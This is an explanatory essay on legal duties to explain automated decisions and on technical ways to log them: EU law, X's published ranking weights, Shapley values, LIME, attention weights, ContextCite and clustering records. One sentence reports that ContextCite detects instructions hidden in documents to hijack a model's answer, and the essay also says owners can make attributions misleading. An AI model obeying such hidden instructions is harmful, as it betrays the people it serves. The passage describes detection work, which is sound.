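Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted those words in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to produce the result.

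Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty, because most people couldn't understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This counterfactual test suits the scorecard well. The lender could tell the applicant that 10 more points for history would have led to an approval, and explain how long a history earns them. The lender would still have to choose which changes to mention, since extra points for income or card use would also have led to an approval.

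A company that objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. The authority or court may therefore examine weights that stay hidden from the applicant. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. It would therefore be risky for a lender to rely on the officer's 73 seconds to avoid the rule.

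Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which people play a larger part. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation using a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers creditworthiness assessments but does not mention weights, so a lender could probably comply by saying that the model's score was decisive and that debts mattered most, without giving a number. The right is also subject to exceptions in other EU or national law, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it.

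It is debatable whether an applicant can use Article 86 yet. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the article is outside the chapter that the July 2026 amendments postponed. But that chapter contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and the duties to keep logs. A lender could therefore argue that the right has no effect on credit decisions until 2 December 2027.

### EU rules on ranking

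Two other EU laws come closer to requiring companies to state weights, though they apply to platforms that rank products or services, not to lenders. The platform-to-business regulation, which has applied since July 2020, protects businesses that sell through online marketplaces, app stores and similar services. Under Article 5, a platform must state in its terms the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. "Parameters" means criteria such as price or customer ratings, not the stored numbers in a neural network. If sellers can pay for a better position, the platform must explain how that works. Search engines must publish a similar description of their ranking.

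The platform doesn't have to reveal its algorithm, or any information that would be reasonably certain to let people harm consumers by manipulating the results. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, arguing that newer laws had largely overtaken it. This proposal was separate from the one that became the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act. Article 5 still binds platforms until a repeal takes effect.

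Since February 2024, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act has required all but the smallest online platforms to tell users the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show each person. Platforms must identify the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change the parameters.

The article doesn't require numbers. A platform could say that it ranks posts you are likely to reply to above posts you are likely to "like", because a reply shows more interest. That would be true whether replies counted twice as much as likes or a hundred times as much. Regulators can ask the largest platforms for a fuller account of how their systems work, but the regulators don't have to publish it.

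### X's first published weights

The social network X has published numbers that Article 27 doesn't require. It was still called Twitter on 31 March 2023, when it released much of the code behind its "For You" feed. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute and called it the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. For each post and each viewer, the system estimates the probability that the viewer will take various actions, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

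score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(report) + …

*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* reports that Twitter's main code set the formula's weights to a default of 0.0 and that the working values came from a separate repository. Researchers at CSMaP, New York University's centre for the study of social media and politics, reported that a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered for 75. Twitter soon changed the file, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a new weight for replies of 13.5, half the earlier figure. Anyone investigating a post from that period would need to know which version of the file was in use that day.

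Many people got the numbers wrong anyway. A list that Social Media Today (2023) reproduced gave likes a boost of 30, retweets 20 and replies 1, almost the reverse of the formula. CSMaP pointed out that people had mistaken search settings for the feed's weights.

Narayanan found that the real formula included no prediction of how long someone would linger over a post, which he thought was a good sign, because people also linger over things they don't value. The formula gave feedback such as "not interested" a large negative weight, so users could improve their feeds by giving it. The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 2 to 4. He warned against reading this as two to four times the audience, since a score's effect on reach depends on the post, the viewer and how people react.

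Twitter did not release the trained models that estimated the probabilities, their training data, or most of the code for detecting posts that broke its rules. A software engineer told Fortune (2023) anonymously that the "actual magic is in some machine learning models". Narayanan accepted that releasing the models or the data would have violated users' privacy. Without them, though, nobody outside Twitter could work out why a particular person saw a particular tweet.

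### The 2026 releases

In January 2026 X published the code of a new system. It uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, adapted from Grok-1, which was built by Elon Musk's company xAI. X had already described its main ranker as a neural network in the 2023 repository. The new system still estimates probabilities, and its last step is still a weighted sum.

X left the weights out of this version of the code, though they had been the most useful item in the 2023 release. A third-party guide by cloudai-x shows a calculation from the new version that multiplies a 12% chance of a like by FAVORITE_WEIGHT, with no value given. An outsider could see that likes and replies both counted, but not which counted for more. *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, 2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell,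 as saying that the code was "redacted" and that using it for an audit was "not really possible at all".

Musk had promised a new release every four weeks, with notes on the changes, according to PPC Land (2026). In May, X (2026) added a version of the ranking process that outsiders could run from end to end. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, dates the release of the working weights to 13 August.

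Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and −234 for reporting a post. Muting an author has a weight of about −59 and blocking one −31. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, explains that these weights multiply the probability that this viewer will take each action, and that the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. Many users had mistakenly divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The table applies four of the published weights to one post and two viewers, using invented probabilities.

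| Action | Weight | Probability, viewer A | Contribution, viewer A | Probability, viewer B | Contribution, viewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.1% | −0.234 |
| Total | | | 0.097 | | −0.114 |

For viewer A, the possible like adds more than twice as much to the total as the possible report subtracts, although the like's weight is 468 times smaller. Viewer B's chance of reporting the post is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, which is enough to make the total negative. The system then ranks the post below every post with a total of zero or more.

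The weights don't show how much X values each action. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that, according to the code, they also account for how often people take each action, because a rare action needs a large weight to have any effect. A reader of X's file therefore can't tell how much of the −234 weight on reports reflects the harm in a reported post and how much reflects the rarity of reports. MYCIN's certainty factors had a similar defect, since one number combined the strength of the evidence with the importance of the disease.

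Further rules change the score after the sum. The system multiplies scores by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. It also lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, so the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. A second post from an account the viewer doesn't follow keeps about 47% of its score, a reduction that the table of weights doesn't show. When two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20.

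The August release also let outsiders see a change of policy. Each second the model expects someone to spend on a post now adds 0.004 to the post's score, so 125 expected seconds add as much as a like the model predicts with certainty. Narayanan had been glad not to find this kind of signal in 2023.

Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, says people can run the released ranker themselves, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. They could therefore change one thing about a test post and see how its score changes. To reproduce a real person's feed, they would also need that person's history on X and everything that filters the posts. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X has withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules,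 saying spammers would exploit them.

X has also begun testing a page called "Under the Hood", where a randomly chosen group of users can see which visibility labels it has applied to their accounts and posts. The code shows what a label can do, but neither the code nor the page shows outsiders the calculation that led the withheld systems to apply it.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether X runs the code it publishes. Musk promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Kumari reports that outside researchers reviewed the August code before its release, but that review doesn't show what X's servers do with the code afterwards. A published hash of the model, with proofs for a random sample of feeds, would be much better evidence.

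Even if the code matches exactly, the published weights apply to likes, replies and reports, not to the content of posts. A researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from a German media research institute on the January release, argued that Musk would not need anyone to write a political slant into the code. The model could learn from users' behaviour that angry posts attract replies, and the weight on replies would then push those posts up the feed. Nobody can confirm or refute this by reading the weights, because the file has no entry for anger. Someone would have to give the model angry and calm versions of the same post and compare the probabilities it outputs.

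## Computing weights for a model that has no readable ones

Software can automatically run comparisons like the one between angry and calm posts for every decision, and log the results as a feature attribution with one number for each input. The entry for the lender's refusal might then include the field "missed payment −24, debts −10".

To fill that field, the software makes altered copies of the application, with some inputs removed or replaced. It runs the model on each copy, then uses a formula to turn the scores into one number per input. This method doesn't require reading the model's parameters, but someone has to choose the formula, and reasonable formulas can give very different numbers for the same decision.

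### Sharing out the credit for one score

Suppose a model gives 80 points to an applicant with a high income and a long credit history. The software tries every combination of those two inputs.

| What the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 20 |
| High income only | 50 |
| Long history only | 30 |
| Both | 80 |

The two inputs together raised the score by 60 points. Adding only income to the empty application raised it by 30 points and adding only history raised it by 10, which leaves 20 points unexplained. Removing income from the full application lowered the score by 50 points and removing history lowered it by 30, which is 20 points too many. The totals differ from 60 because a long history adds 20 more points when the applicant also has a high income. The first method leaves out those 20 points, and the second counts them twice.

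The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to share the winnings of a game among players who help one another. Applied to a model, his method adds the inputs in every possible order, notes how far the score rises as each one arrives, and takes the average. If income comes first, it adds 30 and history then adds 30. If history comes first, it adds 10 and income then adds 50. Income's Shapley value is therefore 40 and history's is 20, which together make 60. For any number of inputs n, the Shapley value of input i is

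φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when the model receives only those inputs. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is 1/2.

Shapley showed that only this formula satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

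- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the score with all the inputs and the score with none.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always add the same amount receive the same value.
- Null player: an input that never changes the score receives zero.
- Additivity: if a model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, each input's value is the sum of its values in those two models.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned the idea into SHAP, a widely used method that gives each input a value for each prediction. They proved that their solution is the only one of its type with a set of desirable properties. The proof does not make 40 and 20 the "true" weights. The right number for income is 30 for someone asking how much a high income adds for an applicant with nothing else in their favour, and 50 for someone asking how much this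 applicant would lose without it.

Mixing up these questions can lead to a wrong prediction about the decision. If the pass mark is 60, the lender would have refused the applicant without a long history, because the model would have given a score of 50. A reader of the log might instead subtract history's Shapley value of 20 from the score of 80, get 60, and conclude that the applicant would still have passed.

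In another case, either of two inputs is enough. A payslip and a bank statement might both prove the same salary, so that either one or both together raise the score from 20 to 70. Removing them one at a time gives each a weight of zero, so the record omits the 50 points they added. The Shapley value gives each document 25, which accounts for all 50 points. But a different model, in which each document independently added 25 points, would produce the same two values and the same score of 70. Without the payslip, the applicant's score would drop to 45 under that model but stay at 70 under the first.

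### The cost of trying every combination

Two inputs have four combinations, twenty have 1,048,576, and thirty have more than a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that calculating exact Shapley values is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast in general as the number of inputs grows. SHAP software therefore usually estimates them from a sample of combinations. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) also lists separate, faster versions for linear models, decision trees and neural networks. Sampling can give slightly different values on each run, so the log needs to include the number of samples and the random seed as well as the values.

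### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME approximates the model near one case, according to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). The software makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attribution. They resemble a scorecard's weights but hold only for applications similar to this one. Unlike Shapley values, LIME's effects are not guaranteed to add up to the prediction, according to *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019).

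Integrated gradients uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. The software draws a straight line from a baseline case to the actual case, calculates the gradient at points along it, and averages the results:

attribution of input i = (actual value − baseline value) × (average gradient for input i along the line)

These attributions also add up to the difference between the two outputs. Calculating a gradient normally requires the model's parameters, so a lender that rents a hosted model usually can't use this method. LIME and the general version of SHAP require only running the model.

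### What counts as a missing input

A model that expects an income usually cannot run without one, so the software has to substitute another value, called the baseline. The choice of baseline can change the attribution more than the choice of method does. The neural-network unit with a penalty of max(0, 20 × missed payments + debt percentage − 50) is an example. A person with one missed payment and debts at 40% of income receives a penalty of 10. The baseline could be someone with no missed payments and no debts, or the average applicant, with 0.2 missed payments and debts at 35%. Both baselines receive a penalty of zero.

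| Method | Missed payment, from zero | Debts, from zero | Missed payment, from average | Debts, from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one input with its baseline value | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.3 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 2.4 |

Integrated gradients makes debts twice as important as the missed payment when the baseline is zero, but makes the missed payment about three times as important as debts when the baseline is the average. A cryptographic proof of either calculation would be valid, but would not settle which baseline to use. Choosing one is harder here than for a scorecard, where changing the baseline only shifts each input's points. Here, it also changes how much of the inputs' joint effect each input receives.

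Correlated inputs, which tend to rise and fall together, make the choice harder still. The SHAP approximations described in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* assume that inputs are independent. If the software replaces an applicant's age and leaves the rest of the form alone, the model may have to score a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history. No such person appears in its training data, and the score may be unrelated to how the model scores real applicants. The alternative is to fill each gap with values that are plausible given the rest of the form, but this can give weight to an input the model never uses because that input is correlated with one it does use.

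*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. Suppose income and rent nearly always move together. One training run might produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on rent. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the two inputs unordered and so isn't complete. The proof is short and has been checked by computer.

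This does little harm in the log of a single decision, which is meant to show what one model did. It matters more when the lender retrains the model. Two applicants with identical forms could receive different main reasons a month apart, even though the new model is no more accurate than the old one and the lender's policy hasn't changed.

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when the methods named different top inputs, put them in a different order, or gave them opposite signs. Differences in the numbers bothered them less, since 24 thought values from different methods weren't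 comparable. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing an applicant in one explanation and against refusal in another.

The team then measured disagreement among six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which contain seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally greater on German data about 1,000 loan applicants, with 20 inputs each. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, using words as inputs, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words.

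Results for images were more mixed. LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both treated patches of the image as inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When gradient methods treated every pixel as an input, two of them showed almost no correlation (0.001). Part of the disagreement seems to come from how finely people divide the input.

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners and researchers pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When the explanations disagreed and SHAP was an option, they chose it about two-thirds of the time. SHAP may deserve its popularity, but that popularity is not evidence that it explained those predictions correctly.

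Every method in the table above correctly applied its own definition to a formula anyone can read, and the attributions still differed. The disagreement therefore doesn't mean that only one of them is right, but it does mean that an auditor can't treat "the attribution" as a measurement like a time or a version number. A lender that logs only the method with the most convenient answer can keep an accurate log that still explains its decisions poorly.

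One response is to train models so that the methods agree more often. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to adjust the amount of disagreement during training. This would spare users some confusion, but it would make agreement weaker evidence for an auditor, because two methods that agree as a result of training could still both be wrong about what drives the model. According to earlier research that Krishna and colleagues cite, a model's owner can also make attributions misleading.

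### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked how well attributions answer an applicant's questions, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate effect for each input, an input's value depends only on its own effect.

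Consider a model whose only input is income. The baseline is an income of €30,000, which scores 28, and the applicant earns €50,000 and scores 48. Any complete method must credit income with +20. One model that fits these numbers adds a point for every extra €1,000. In another, the score rises to 58 at €45,000, then falls by 2 points for every further €1,000, which also gives 48 at €50,000. With €1,000 more, the applicant would score 49 under the first model and 46 under the second. The attribution is +20 in both cases, so it cannot show whether a higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score.

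The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose an auditor has to decide between two descriptions of how a model behaves near this applicant, for example "more income helps" and "more income hurts". The auditor sees the attribution and applies some rule to it. Then, whatever the rule is,

(lowest rate of correct answers when the first description is true) + (lowest rate when the second is true) ≤ 1

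Among the models that fit the description, the lowest rate is for the one the rule gets wrong most often. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee a higher total than guessing.

The result depends on two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline must include values outside the small range the auditor is asking about. In the example, €30,000 is far from €50,000. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to include one that behaves in any given way near the applicant and bends in straight segments elsewhere, so that its attribution equals any chosen number. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this, but a scorecard that adds a fixed number of points per unit isn't, so its attribution does reveal the weight.

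Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst-case guarantee matters for trained models, using five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and tried to work out from the attributions whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The networks were small, but attributions seem unlikely to become more reliable as models grow more complicated.

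Researchers have drawn the kind of conclusion that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the measured survival benefit. A value near zero can also result when an input has large effects that cancel out between the baseline and the input's actual value.

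The theorem does not rule out every method. Attributions still correctly divide the gap between an output and a baseline. They also recover the behaviour of linear models, and a gradient is reliable for very small changes. Above all, an auditor can run the model repeatedly on the exact changes in question. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model is sensitive to 5% changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change.

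A small credit model might complete 20,000 runs in seconds, but running a language model that many times for every applicant would cost far too much. Applicants rarely need a full account of the model's behaviour, so the lender could run the model just three more times and log the score without the missed payment, with debts five percentage points lower, and with both changes. The lender could then answer three questions that applicants often ask, and the combined run would help it identify reasons that can substitute for one another.

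### Attention weights as a ready-made log

Language models already compute something that looks like a record of what they weighed. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each of its layers contains many attention heads. A head gives each earlier token a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the lists of numbers that represent those tokens. The model computes these attention weights afresh for every text, unlike its parameters, which are stored. Anyone with access to the model's internal values could save the attention weights without running the model again.

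Since 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*, researchers have disputed whether attention weights are also input weights. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often had little correlation with gradient-based measures of importance, and that they could often find a completely different set of attention weights that led to the same prediction, according to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020). They argued that if a model would have reached the same answer while attending to other words, the words it did attend to can't be the reason for the answer. Also in 2019, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith ran a more direct test by setting the highest attention weight to zero. They found that the prediction often stayed the same, according to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022).

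Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what counts as an explanation. An alternative set of weights shows that attention is not the only possible explanation, but it may still be one. They also objected that tests have to take the whole model into account. Jain and Wallace had swapped in new attention weights after training, and a model might never have learned such weights by itself. The survey reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter found it difficult to train models to make the same predictions with different attention, though this depended on the task. The alternative weights they found also performed poorly in a simpler model, whereas the original weights helped it, so the original weights had captured something real about the words. On some datasets, though, giving every word equal attention worked about as well, which suggests that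 attention hardly mattered there.

That exchange was mostly about small, older networks with a single attention mechanism. A transformer with 32 layers of 32 heads computes 1,024 attention weights for each earlier token every time it produces a new token, so people also have to decide how to combine them. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

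A token with a high attention weight can have little effect on a head's output, because the output also depends on the token's value. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the average, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes how attention often piles up on the first tokens of a text, or on special markers, even when they are not central to its meaning. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that these first tokens add very little to the output. The paper multiplies each attention weight by the relative size of the token's value and by how closely the value's direction matches the output's. In tests that intervened on the models, this product identified important tokens better than attention weights alone.

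Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly increased the attention that four language models give to small grammatical words and punctuation. In the models where they report the change, attention to those tokens rose by 16–24%, but predictions did not improve. Two models showed no effect, one showed tentative signs of harm, and one had mixed effects that roughly cancelled out. The largest model had only about 3 billion parameters, and the researchers confirmed the shift in attention only at short distances, so the result may not apply to the systems that companies use. Even so, it counts against the idea that attention weights measure influence.

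Researchers still use attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a court case, presents the sentences with the highest attention as useful explanations, then removes them to see whether the prediction changes. This test is sensible, but the evidence about influence comes from the removal, and the attention weights only help choose which sentences to remove. By 2026 few people could defend raw attention weights as a log of what a model weighed, though the more modest claim that they contain usable information about it has held up better.

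### Tracing an answer to passages

The most useful inputs to record for the lender's language model are probably the passages in the applicant's file. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between passages that support a statement and passages that caused the model to produce it. If the model misread the employer's letter as a notice of dismissal, the letter would be a cause of the refusal without supporting it. A search for supporting passages would miss the letter, and a list of sources supplied by the model might miss it too.

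ContextCite finds which sentences caused an answer by removing text. It splits the documents into sentences, leaves out a random selection, and calculates how likely the model is to produce its original answer from the rest. After repeating this with different selections, it fits a linear formula that predicts the likelihood from which sentences were present. Each sentence's coefficient is its attribution. The fitting procedure sets most coefficients to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98.

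To check the attributions, the team removed the top-scoring sentences and measured how far the likelihood of the answer fell. They also tested whether the formula could predict the effect of removing random sets of sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives on three sets of tasks and two models. Averaged attention weights did nearly as well on one of the models and poorly on the other, so a lender would need to test its own model before relying on them. ContextCite can also help find instructions hidden in a document to hijack the model's answer. When researchers planted such instructions, it ranked the hidden text as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time.

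Thirty-two runs per statement is still a lot if the lender wants an attribution for every sentence of every decision. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a successor to ContextCite that reduces the computation by learning how much weight to give each attention head. It removes random text from 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and finds the combination of heads that best predicts the effects. This one-time training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Attributing a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, and the results are about as accurate as those of methods that remove text every time. Compared with 32 runs per answer, AT2 saves computation overall after a little over 2,000 answers. It needs access to the model's internals, while ContextCite needs only the likelihood of a given answer, though some hosted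 services don't provide that either.

AT2 also suggests a reasonable way to settle the argument over attention. Averaging all the heads gave poor attributions for some models, but a weighted combination of the same numbers worked well once the researchers had calibrated it against the effects of removing inputs. The calibration is specific to one model, so the lender would have to repeat it when the model changed.

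These accuracy figures share a weakness, because the researchers used removal both to compute or calibrate the attributions and to score them. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* by giving models passages containing false statements, for example that a football club from Newport in Wales has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that had previously answered "Newport" and now answered "Ankara" must have taken the new answer from the passage, so the researchers knew which text an attribution should highlight.

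Sun and colleagues tried four methods on five language models. The best was MechLight, their own adaptation of research on which attention heads handle supplied text. Averaged attention and integrated gradients performed badly in most situations. Every method became less accurate as the text grew longer. When there were two passages, removing words one at a time and integrated gradients both tended to favour the later passage, while the attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. The study did not test ContextCite or AT2, and its questions had one-word answers, unlike a lender's judgement about a whole file. The position bias is still worrying for a log, because document order could affect which document appears to be the main reason even if the model ignored the order.

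The lender's case is easier than most because only three documents reached the model. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calculates Shapley values for retrieved documents and recommends as many model calls as there are combinations, up to a limit of ten per document. Three documents have eight combinations, so the lender could try them all and log the eight results with the Shapley values. An auditor could then see whether the bank statement and the employer's letter reinforced each other or contained the same information. The three Shapley values alone would not show this.

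## Recording how data was grouped

With only three documents, the lender can test every combination. A system that reads thousands of public comments or customer files can't, so it often sorts them into clusters and works with those. The sorting changes how much weight each item gets, sometimes before any model has scored anything.

### From records to points

Clustering software usually compares texts using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a passage, and developers train the network to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. One such network, all-mpnet-base-v2, produces 768 numbers for each passage, which serve as the coordinates of a point in 768-dimensional space. Customer records already consist largely of numbers, so each column can serve as a coordinate, but someone has to choose the units.

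A common way to group the points is k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the software picks k starting centres, often k of the points at random. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until no point changes group. The aim is to make the following sum as small as possible, where c_j is the centre of group j:

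cost = Σ_j Σ_(x in group j) (distance from x to c_j)²

Suppose a lender uses income and missed payments to sort four customers into two groups, choosing the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between customers and their group's centre. Two customers earn €20,000 and two earn €50,000, and one in each pair has missed a payment. With income in tens of thousands of euros, the points are (2, 0), (2, 1), (5, 0) and (5, 1). Grouping by income leaves each customer 0.5 from a centre, so the total is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Grouping by missed payments leaves each customer 1.5 from a centre, so the total is 4 × 2.25 = 9. If the lender records income in hundreds of thousands instead, the total for grouping by income is still 1, but the total for grouping by missed payments falls to 0.09. The change of units alone makes grouping by missed payments the best choice.

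The random start can matter as much as the units. Suppose income is again in tens of thousands and the software starts from the two low earners. Each high earner is nearer to the low earner with the same payment record, so the software groups customers by missed payments. It moves the centres and stops, because every customer is already in the group with the nearer centre. The total squared distance from customers to their centres is 9, and the software never finds the grouping that would reduce it to 1. This happens with two of the six possible pairs of starting customers, so analysts usually try several starts and keep the grouping with the lowest total.

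### What the record has to contain

The general log fields, such as times and software versions, aren't enough to reproduce a grouping or to argue with it. A usable record also needs these:

| Field | Example | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Text and embedding model | Full comments; all-mpnet-base-v2 | A different model, or a summary in place of the full text, moves the points |
| Distance measure and units | Straight-line distance; income in €10,000s | Units can decide which grouping is best |
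| Method and number of groups | k-means, k = 12 | Larger k splits topics that smaller k merges |
| Random seed and number of starts | Seed 7; best of 10 starts | Different starts can give different groups |
| Each item's group and distances | Group 3; 0.48 from its centre, 0.49 from the next | Shows which items nearly went elsewhere |
| Discarded items | 212 comments, with the reason for each | Discarding an item gives it no weight |
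| Names of the groups | A language model, from 50 sample comments | Readers often see only the name |
| Counting rule | One vote per comment | Determines each group's share |

Discarded items are easy to overlook because some software discards them automatically. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) explains that BERTopic, a tool for grouping text, labels sentences that fit no topic "−1". If an analyst calculates each topic's share from the remaining sentences, the shares add up to 100% and don't show that any sentences were left out.

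### Ten comments and three counting rules

Suppose a council receives ten comments on a plan to close a road. Six are near-copies of a letter that a campaign circulated, and the other four are unrelated to one another. How much weight the campaign gets depends on how the council groups the comments and what it counts.

| Counting rule | Campaign's weight | Weight of each other comment |
|---|---|---|
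| Every comment counts equally | 60% | 10% |
| Two groups, campaign and others, count equally | 50% | 12.5% |
| The copies form one group beside four single comments | 20% | 20% |

All three calculations are correct. Counting by comment makes sense if the council wants to know how many residents objected, because each of the six people who sent the same letter is a separate objector, but it is less suitable for finding out how many different arguments the council received. Giving all ten comments to a language model without grouping them isn't neutral, because repetition can sway such a model.

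Britain's Department for Work and Pensions consulted the public on disability benefits in 2025. Incubator for AI, the government team that built the analysis software, reports in *Consult Evaluation* (2025) that it analysed responses from a third-party campaign website separately from the main set. This kept the campaign from changing the main percentages, but someone still had to decide how much the separate results should count.

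### Whether a second run gives the same groups

An analyst can test how much a grouping depends on chance by running the software again with a different seed. The group numbers may have changed, so the analyst compares the runs by looking at pairs of items. Two runs agree about a pair if both put the items together or both keep them apart. The grouping by income and the grouping by missed payments agree on two of the six pairs of customers, or 1/3.

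Even random groupings agree on some pairs. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

ARI = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

There are three ways to split four customers into two groups of two. One matches the grouping by income exactly, and the other two each agree with it on 1/3 of the pairs of customers, so a random choice would agree on 5/9 on average. The index is therefore (1/3 − 5/9) / (1 − 5/9) = −0.5. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones average 0, so these two groupings agree less than random ones would on average.

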